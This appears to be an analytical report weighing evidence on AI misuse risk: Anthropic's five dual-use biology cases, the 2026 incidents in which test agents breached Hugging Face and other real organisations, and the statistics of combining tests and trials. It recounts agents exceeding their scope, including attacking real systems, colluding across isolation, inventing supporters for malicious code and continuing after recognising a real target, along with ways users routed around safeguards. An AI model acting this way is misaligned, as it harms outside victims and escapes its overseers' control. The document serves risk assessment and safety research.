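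The communities for the later stages have only about 9% of all posts and comments, so they would contain fewer mentions of AI even if criminals used it equally at every stage. People also use forums to learn and compare methods, and someone in the middle of a fraud has little reason to describe it there. The study supports the finding that criminals use AI mainly for preparation, but it can't show how much they use it once a fraud is under way.

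## Reported misuse in biology

Biology has no record of misuse comparable to that of hacking, where victims can often confirm what intruders took and investigators can compare thousands of break-ins. Biological attacks are very rare, and research that could lead to one often looks the same as research on vaccines. In the September 2026 report that also covered its recent hacking cases, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons, though none of the five was an attack.

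### The five cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, along with most details of the research. It described the users as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All five cases involved dual-use research. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected in each case that the researchers had links to a government or military in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both.

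| Subject | User | Model | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Scientists on an unauthorized access platform, with work planned at a military institute | Not named | Editing research documents |
| Bird flu | A researcher in an unsupported region | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Planning studies, analysing data and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Opus 5 | Drafting a whole grant application |
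| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not named | Building a collection of toxins and software to optimize them |
| Other toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Not named | Redesigning toxins by computer and writing progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do *gain-of-function research*, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. They had used a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude through a service that doesn't store conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days. Claude later edited documents from the same research, so Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

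The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plans were at an early stage, but the data suggested that the research group already had samples of the virus.

In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5 wrote the application, including the main hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifier didn't intervene because the proposal focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

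The classifier also mostly did not interfere with the two toxin projects. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but these researchers were designing new molecules, mostly for medical purposes such as better painkillers.

Some coverage got these facts wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used the models to develop such weapons, but Anthropic did not claim this. The subtitle of *Anthropic report*, an article by the physician Céline Gounder (2026), says that Anthropic blocked "five concerning chats", but Claude gave some help in all five cases.

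### Thirty days of research

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* overstates this finding by describing all 35 as potentially concerning. As Gounder points out, Anthropic didn't say how many were concerning, but if "most" means more than half, the number could be no higher than about 17 and may be much lower.

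The sweep gives a better idea of typical use than the five cases, which Anthropic chose as illustrations, because it also counted harmless projects. But it can't show how often scientists misuse Claude, because it covered only institutions that Anthropic already worried about, and only activity that Anthropic could connect to them. A scientist who used a reseller and never mentioned an employer would probably not appear in it. The sweep also covered only one 30-day period, so it can't show whether such work is becoming more common.

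### Why a conversation rarely reveals intent

Anthropic argues that people who openly say they want to cause harm are often not very sophisticated, since a more careful person would present the same request as medical research. Even a sincere researcher might be helping a weapons programme without knowing it. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had used a chatbot, the conversation would have looked innocent because the scientist's intentions were innocent.

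If an innocent-looking conversation can conceal a weapons programme, as this argument holds, then hardly any conversation can clear a scientist of suspicion, and the evidence has to come from other sources.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it isn't possible to determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, their institution and its funding, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active programme. He also pointed out that the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement doesn't show that the research was for weapons either, since the US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its own troops.

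The most obvious reason for suspicion is that the researchers tried to hide. Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function research, argues in *Anthropic Park 2* that conscientious scientists doing basic research don't conceal their identities and get around safeguards. He faults Koblentz for a lack of concern, but Koblentz did tell Gounder that the concealment could indicate a weapons programme, or could mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their work and careers. An expert in AI and biosecurity who spoke to Gounder anonymously also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around a geographic block.

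Everyone who uses Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to bypass the block, whatever they are working on, so hiding one's location is very weak evidence of intent. In the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus cases, an intermediary also did much of the hiding, and it is unclear how much the scientists knew about it.

The fifth researcher's instruction to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports is more informative. But even a strong warning sign can be misleading when weapons work is rare. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose that 10,000 scientists use a model for research on dangerous organisms and ten of them work for a weapons programme. Half of those ten ask for vague descriptions, as do 1% of the others, perhaps to protect unpublished results. That makes 5 weapons scientists and about 100 ordinary ones, so a scientist who asks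 for vagueness has only about a 5% chance of working on weapons. That could justify an investigation, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

Anthropic concluded that it needs information about accounts and institutions to check who its users are, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It also wants to keep enough data to detect misuse. Such checks would supply some of the context that Koblentz says is missing, but they would also give a private company more control over research. According to Wain-Hobson, Kristian Andersen, a scientist whom the journal *Science* interviewed, called the work in the cases basic research and worried that companies could decide which research is dangerous and shut it down.

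### Comparing the cases with the tests

The bird flu case offers the most direct comparison with sandbox results, because Anthropic named the models and estimated how much they had helped. It judged that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 gave mainly clerical help and that the uplift was limited. This matches its view that its 2025 models, including the stronger Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

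However, Anthropic made both judgements. Its investigators presumably knew how the models had performed in tests before they estimated the uplift, and the company cites its understanding of the models' abilities to support the estimate. The "clerical" help also included coming up with ideas for studies and designing them, which many scientists would consider part of the research itself. Anthropic could get a more independent check by asking outside virologists to read the conversations, without knowing which model was involved, and estimate how much time or expertise the answers would have saved.

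The agreement also depends on which test results one uses. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above the experts' average on the written virology test. From that score alone, a reader might have expected the newer Sonnet 4 to be useful in research. If Anthropic is right about the bird flu case, the test poorly predicted how much a model could help a practising scientist, who already knows many of the answers.

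The cases provide little evidence about novices, who took part in most of the trials. Company tests have also focused on novices. In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed whether these tests measured a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. When Anthropic activated stronger protections for Opus 4, it was also concerned about people with basic technical backgrounds. That precaution is compatible with the company's view that Opus 4 could do little for a sophisticated user, because a beginner can learn a lot from advice that an expert doesn't need.

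The scientists in these cases were trained, and at least some had access to laboratories. The Cambridge trial tested novices, so its finding of no significant uplift in laboratory work neither supports nor contradicts what Anthropic saw.

For people like these, a model may be more likely to save time than to enable work they couldn't otherwise do. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said scientists could have achieved every example he had seen in Anthropic's report without AI, according to Wain-Hobson. But Eloit also thought that AI made the methods accessible to more people, and that the risk of someone discovering new ways to make a virus more harmful was "very real".

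The value of the saved time depends on the stage of the project. If a scientist spends four weeks on a grant application and three years on the experiments, a model that writes the application in an hour shortens the project by about 2.5%. The model could matter more if it lets the scientist pursue several proposals or improves the experimental design. Anthropic's account shows that Opus 5 can write a complete application quickly, but not whether the application was good or the experiments would have worked.

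### Where blocked users went

Safeguards make these records harder to compare with the tests, because they change which model people use. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developer added a system that sent prompts to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. The developer's test of the system counted any such prompt that reached Claude as a failure. Claude wrote much of the system's code, after the developer described the system to it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

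Anthropic can't see what happens after a prompt is sent to another company's model, and it didn't name the competitor's model or say whether that model answered. Anthropic could therefore record a successful block even if the scientist got the same help from that model a few seconds later.

The bird flu researcher stayed with Claude but used only models from Claude's weakest class. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, which block work on making pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic. That is plausible, but price or habit could also explain the choice. Anthropic mentions no blocked attempt to use a stronger model for this research.

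Such displacement could greatly distort the evidence. Suppose 100 scientists want help with risky experiments, and the strongest model would usefully help 60 of them but a weaker one only 10. If safeguards block all 100 from the strongest model, 50 might switch to the developer's weaker model and 50 to a competitor. The developer would then see 50 users, about five of whom got useful help. Someone who took that 10% as a measure of what AI can do for such scientists would badly underestimate the strongest model, which could have helped 60%.

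The 10% would still be a fair estimate of what users got from that developer with its safeguards working, but it wouldn't show what they could get if the safeguards failed or if they obtained an equally capable model without safeguards. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how much those models could help with this kind of research.

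Displacement doesn't explain all the cases. The orthopoxvirus application ran on Opus 5 without interruption, and the toxin researchers met little resistance. These cases show the help people can get when their work falls outside what the classifier was built to stop.

### Outside checks and other disclosures

Outsiders can't check the five cases. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims nobody could verify. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the scientists' names, because it had no proof of wrongdoing and identifying them could have put them at risk. But without the names, nobody outside can publish a separate investigation of the same events, as Microsoft did for the Russian hacking campaign. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with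 government authorities and the affected AI companies, which may be able to confirm some of them.

Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. Google has since described one incident much more briefly. According to Wain-Hobson, the company told the BBC that someone had tried to get Gemini to write a full technical guide to making biological weapons. The intent is easier to infer than in Anthropic's cases, but an attempt alone doesn't show that the person received useful instructions or could have followed them. Google DeepMind also monitors behaviour and runs targeted analyses of its logs to look for suspicious activity, according to The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program*.

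Government accusations about biological weapons programmes are a different kind of disclosure. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University whom Wain-Hobson quotes, noted that the US State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of having such programmes and suspects China and Iran. Those accusations could be relevant to a case like Anthropic's, but they don't show that any programme used AI. Endy thought that current chatbots had not fundamentally changed the threat from biological weapons, but that AI models that specialize in biology might change it.

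Tests by experts can look like misuse in news coverage. In April 2026, biosecurity specialists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had volunteered steps he hadn't thought to ask about. This is worrying because a novice might not know what to ask. But Relman was testing the safeguards, and an expert's alarm at an answer doesn't show how much the answer would help a novice who also had a search engine. The companies replied that the information was already public and did not enable real-world harm.

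Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for detecting and disclosing the cases but warned that it had done so voluntarily, according to Gounder. He said no US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security. Gounder adds that no US law required Anthropic to publish its findings. Another company could have found similar cases without disclosing them, or never looked, so a lack of reports from a company isn't evidence that nobody misused its models.

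## Test agents that reached real computer systems in 2026

In 2026, some AI agents attacked real organisations' systems on the open internet during hacking exercises set by testers at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Nobody had asked the agents to attack real systems, whereas in the misuse cases people decided what to use the model for.

These incidents are unplanned evidence about whether an agent that can hack a practice target can also hack a live one, which simulated tests can't settle. In every case, the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. A customer using the released products would have faced more obstacles.

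### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service. The company didn't yet know whose model it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can write a working exploit for a software flaw. The company had intended to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

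According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator access to a connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single processing unit to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

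The damage to customers was limited. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face also found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

This is the best-corroborated of the incidents. Hugging Face detected and described the break-in before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. This showed that the two companies had traced the same attack. The security firm CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI check its main findings.

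*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

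The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so their work is stronger evidence for the number of agents involved than for what those agents reached at Hugging Face.

AISI scores its simulated range "The Last Ones" by how far an agent gets in a single attempt, whereas hundreds of agents shared discoveries during the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that agents could not have reached alone. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The attack therefore doesn't show that one agent with an ordinary limit on reasoning could have done the same.

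GPT-5.6 Sol achieved less than the research model. One of its agents repeated an attack that other agents had already worked out and ran code on another processing unit, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get broader access. OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July, so other testers can't easily test it on their cyber ranges to see whether its scores would have predicted the break-in.

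ExploitGym scores alone would have been a poor guide to what the agents could do to real systems. No model had solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and some of those may be impossible. But 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this unsolved group. An agent could therefore fail its assigned task and still help break into a real company.

### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

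After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models breached three organisations in six of those runs. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges in an environment run by Irregular, the outside firm that had also tested earlier Claude models. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

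| Model | Real target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Systems that installed a malicious software package it had published | The code ran on 15 systems, and the model used one security company's credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure |
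| An internal research model | A company's online application, found after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke in, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Claude got into the systems using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed. These breaches might never have come to light if Anthropic hadn't checked its own records.

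Anthropic carried out the review with Irregular and did not name the victims, so outsiders can check much less than in the Hugging Face case. When it published, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR. Still, an AI company has little reason to invent an account of its own tests harming strangers, and such an account could lead to calls for prosecution. Schneier asked why the US government wasn't charging OpenAI under its computer-crime law for the Hugging Face attack. A company is more likely to play down what happened.

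The models also responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but decided it wasn't, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Only the internal research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

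This makes a simulated score harder to apply to real attacks. If a model stops when it recognizes a real victim, its score on a practice network will overstate what it would do on a live one. But a hacker can try to keep the model from stopping by claiming that the attack is only a security test, as the hackers in both of Anthropic's 2025 cases did.

OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet from a misconfigured Irregular test environment, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Internet access alone doesn't show that they broke into any computer systems.

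### AISI's runs with live internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on an existing cyber range and a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

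These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The percentages count runs in which a model tried something out of scope, whether or not it worked. The 19 actions weren't independent, because most came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented people to vouch for the code and messaged the project's maintainers. A human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. The agent seems to have picked the wrong project, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

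The most serious attempts failed, but the agents had some minor successes. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code and the agent briefly had access to that person's sandbox. Agents also set up accounts that later agents found and reused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI discovered the activity when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. These checks support the account of what the agents did, though AISI couldn't be sure when an agent recognized that it was dealing with real people.

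AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. "The Last Ones" doesn't include this kind of defence. A model that does well on that range could therefore succeed or fail against a real maintainer, depending on how careful the maintainer is.

### Going back to simulations

Researchers have since studied this behaviour in simulations, where an agent can't harm anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which each scenario gave the model a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often it attacked someone else, such as the maintainer of a public software project. They also used a subset of ten scenarios that had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour, so a rate based on that subset would overstate how common such behaviour is.

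In November, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which covers eight models, including Mythos 5. Another program simulated the responses to the agents' commands, using information from the original incident. Both tests can measure whether a model will attempt an unauthorized attack, but not whether the attack would succeed, because the simulator determines how the target responds.

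The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to reproduce. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first stage, in which agents supposed to work separately began to communicate. The next stage depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure, which an offline test can't rebuild. The replication is therefore useful for studying why the agents started working together, but it doesn't measure a second time how well they could attack a live company.

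### Which skills worked on real systems

Agents found weaknesses, stole credentials and used them to get further into real networks. Cyber ranges test the same kinds of skills, so the incidents show that these skills can also work outside a simulation.

Anthropic's three cases mostly involved easy targets. They are consistent with AISI's earlier conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, although the models and conditions differed.

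The Hugging Face case goes further, because the company had automated monitoring and still lost control of several parts of its network over a weekend before the monitoring exposed the attack. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its earlier response was slower. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can get past some real defences, but weaker evidence that they could do so at a company whose staff respond immediately.

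In August 2025, Pattern Labs predicted that GPT-5 would not automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI now says groups of agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". If Hugging Face counts as reasonably hardened, the limit Pattern Labs described no longer applies to the strongest models, though its forecast for GPT-5 could still have been right.

There is less evidence that the agents could deceive people. AISI's agent failed to persuade the maintainer, even with invented supporters, but one failed attempt is a weak guide to how other people would react.

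### Why there is no success rate

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 0.004%, led to breaches. The total includes runs in which Claude never tried to attack a real system, and the six exclude any failed attempts on real targets, so the percentage measures neither how often Claude attacked real systems nor how often its attacks succeeded.

AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked, so its results can't be combined with Anthropic's. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, but these were steps in one campaign, not separate attacks on comparable companies. Calculating a success rate would require a list of the real systems that agents seriously tried to break into, including those they failed to enter.

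Even with such a list, the targets wouldn't be typical. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. If only one system in 3,000 had an easy weakness, a search of 9,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − (2,999/3,000)⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Finding one is enough for a criminal who will rob anyone, but a particular hospital or bank can learn very little from it about its own risk.

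A malicious user might also get different results from the same model, because they could choose valuable targets, correct the agents' mistakes, and might do more damage with the same access. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, whereas an extortionist would look for data that the company would pay to protect.

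However, most malicious users would face the safeguards that the testers had removed. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal coding product and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. That result is reassuring about accidents but is weaker evidence about misuse, because a hacker would ask for the attack and could write instructions to encourage it.

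## Why the results differ and how to combine them

In 2025, AI greatly improved novices' answers to written biology problems but didn't measurably help novices finish a sequence of laboratory tasks. That September, RAND began a trial in which chatbots gave people little measurable help with hacking. In the same month, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into real organisations. These findings can all be true because the people, tools and tasks differed.

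The table compares six results. The written biology tasks are from Zhang and colleagues' study, and the laboratory work is from Hong and colleagues' trial.

| | Written biology | Laboratory biology | RAND hacking trial | GTG-1002 espionage | "The Last Ones" range | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model date | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 | August 2025 or earlier | September 2025 or earlier | April 2026 | July 2026 |
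| Mode of use | Mainly chatbots | Chatbots | Chatbots | Agents in a custom system | One agent | Hundreds of agents sharing discoveries |
| Person | Novices | Novices | Novices and technical people | Suspected state hackers | None | None |
| Target | Questions and written procedures | Real cells and DNA, harmless virus | Deliberately vulnerable systems | About 30 real organisations | Simulated network, no defenders | Live company with automated monitoring |
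| Endpoint | Correct answer | Three core tasks | Whole attack chain | Break-in and theft of data | All 32 steps | None set in advance |
| Safeguards | Ordinary | No safety classifiers | Ordinary | Hackers lied to get past them | Did not stop the successful runs | Classifiers off |
| Result | About 5% correct without AI, 17% with it | 6.6% finished without AI, 5.2% with it | No significant gain on whole chains | "A handful" of break-ins | 3 of 10 attempts finished | Administrator access in under 13 hours |
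| How it came to light | Researchers recorded everyone | Researchers recorded everyone | Researchers recorded everyone | Anthropic found it and chose to publish | Testers recorded every attempt | The victim detected it |

### Written biology and laboratory work

The two biology studies are the easiest to compare, because both tested novices with models of the same generation. The written results overstated how much AI would help in the laboratory. AI multiplied the odds of a correct written answer by 4.16. If it had done the same for the odds of finishing the laboratory sequence, about 23% of the AI group (17 or 18 people) would have finished, but only four did.

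The laboratory result is imprecise because so few people finished. Its odds ratio is 0.78, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which slightly overlaps the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for the written result. The gap between the two results is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Safeguards can't explain the gap, because the laboratory participants had the less restricted models. One explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. A later analysis suggests that bad advice also had a large effect. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong in molecular cloning.

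Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the correct ones. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task.

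If all 60 had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with the 18% who did in the internet group. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful in the laboratory. The figures on people's choices cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people without AI chose any better. Still, about half of the people who requested materials had a plan that couldn't work, however good their laboratory skills were.

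Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models did. This could explain some of the gap between benchmarks and trials. As Hong and colleagues point out, experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask.

The SecureBio and RAND team says that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes it found, so a new trial could find more uplift. But newer models still struggle to plan a complete cloning experiment. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol, and it failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50. It usually had the basic knowledge but missed checks that an experienced molecular biologist would make automatically. Both findings can be right because Hong and colleagues simplified their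 cloning task. A 2026 model might get that task right and still give a novice a flawed plan for a harder one.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic lab skills. The trial supports them on cell culture, which most novices managed, but not on virus production, which most failed. The two SecureBio articles aren't independent opinions, because Mak worked on both.

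No published trial appears to have separated the effects of wrong advice, poor prompting and lack of manual skill. Researchers could test this by giving one group a correct written plan, another a 2026 chatbot and a third only the internet. If most people with the correct plan still failed, manual skill would be the main barrier. If they did much better than the chatbot group, the main barrier would be wrong advice or poor prompting.

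### The RAND trial and the espionage campaign

The people in RAND's trial and the GTG-1002 hackers used models released at about the same time. The trial's result would have underestimated what hackers could do with AI in September 2025. The sandbox scores of the time would also have been a poor guide, since GPT-5 had solved none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. But RAND studied people below expert level, so it didn't claim to predict what a state hacking group could achieve.

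These two cases differ in nearly every row of the table except the model date. The hackers were skilled and had built a system that let Claude run commands itself. The agent that later solved all of RAND's challenges, in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, also used newer models. No one has tested how much an agent from September 2025 would have helped an experienced hacker.

The difference in endpoints also makes the results look further apart than they are. A trial measures how many people complete a set task, but a hacking group can try many targets and needs only a few successes. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working on any one target. In a trial with 40 people, about two would succeed, and the attack would look almost useless. A group that tried it on 30 organisations would have a 79% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰).

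RAND also recorded everyone who failed, whereas Anthropic published a campaign that it considered remarkable. If 50 other groups had tried something similar that month and failed, we might never have heard about them. Anthropic's account is therefore evidence that such a campaign was possible, but not that it was likely to succeed. If Claude did less of the work than Anthropic estimated, its contribution was closer to what RAND found.

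### Isolated ranges and live systems

Tests on cyber ranges can overstate or understate AI capability. An attack is easier on a range without defenders than on many real networks. But testing one agent at a time, with limited compute, may understate what hundreds of cooperating agents can do.

In the Hugging Face case, the published range results understated what happened. In April 2026, AISI claimed only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended systems, but in July, OpenAI's agents took control of parts of a company that had automated monitoring.

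The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out before either event, was more cautious still. It said AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. It described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from simple errors. That may have been accurate for the models available then, but it was out of date within months. Unreliable agents can also be dangerous. Mythos Preview finished AISI's range in only three of its first ten attempts, but an attacker could do a lot of damage with that success rate.

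It isn't clear that the range itself was the problem, because the research model that did most of the attack on Hugging Face has no public range score. That model may simply have been stronger than the ones AISI had tested.

AISI's own incident is an example of the opposite error. In it, a human maintainer rejected the Mythos 5 agent's malicious code, but "The Last Ones" has nobody in a similar role.

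Testers could measure both errors safely, though neither experiment would replace a human defender. To see how much cooperation helps an attacker, they could let a group of agents share messages on a range and compare the result with the same number of agents working separately. They could also end a run as soon as an agent sets off a certain number of alarms, which would show how much detection hurts an attacker.

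### What an absence of reported misuse is worth

The number of misuse cases that the public can expect to hear about is:

expected visible cases = attempts × success rate × detection rate

If 1,000 criminals use a model to attack companies and 2% succeed, there are 20 successful attacks. If half of these come to light as AI-assisted attacks, we would expect to hear about ten. If 1,000 spies succeed at the same rate but hide more carefully, so that only 5% of their successes come to light, we would expect to hear about one, and there's a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that we would hear about none.

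The detection rate can be low even when victims notice most attacks, because somebody also has to discover that the attacker used AI and then publish the case. If victims notice 60% of successful AI-assisted attacks, investigators discover the AI in 30% of those, and half of those cases are published, only 9% of the attacks are publicly reported as involving AI. A rise in reported cases may therefore mean that attackers are trying more often, that they are succeeding more often, or that investigators have got better at noticing the AI.

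Attempts to make biological weapons are probably so rare that an absence of attacks is weak evidence about the models. Suppose that five groups try to make a weapon and that half of any successes become known. If each group has a 10% chance of success without AI, there is a 77% chance of hearing about no successes. If AI doubles each group's chance to 20%, there is still a 59% chance of hearing about none. Hearing about none is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if AI doesn't help as it is if AI doubles each group's chance of success.

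When the number of attempts is known, statisticians can use the *rule of three*. If something hasn't happened in n independent observations, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its true rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing no events. When p is small, it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

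The rule works well for repeated sandbox tests. OpenAI ran each of its network scenarios 30 times, and GPT-5 never solved one unaided. Its success rate on any one scenario could still have been nearly 10%, which would matter to an attacker with many targets.

The rule is much less useful for misuse, because we rarely know n. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. We can't turn that into a rate without knowing how many agents had the tools and opportunity to start one. We also shouldn't count every chatbot conversation as an observation, because a billion conversations about homework and recipes would produce a tiny upper bound that had nothing to do with weapons.

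Even with a known n, the rule assumes that every event would be detected. If 300 people attempt an attack and no successes are detected, the upper bound is 1% with perfect detection. If only 10% of successes are detected, it is 3 / (300 × 0.1), or 10%. The rule also assumes that the observations are independent. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents could exchange messages, so if one found a way in, hundreds of others could use it, and their results would count as far fewer than 1,200 independent observations. A bound for last year's models also doesn't apply to this year's.

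### A worked example of combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is a way of updating the probability of a claim as new evidence comes in. It multiplies the initial odds that the claim is true by a ratio for each new finding. The ratio is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Take the claim that a certain model at least doubles the share of low-skilled people who can break into a small company's network. Someone who initially gives this a 20% probability has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The table shows how three findings might change those odds. All the numbers are invented.

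| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scores well on a hacking test | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| A small trial finds no significant uplift | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 24% |
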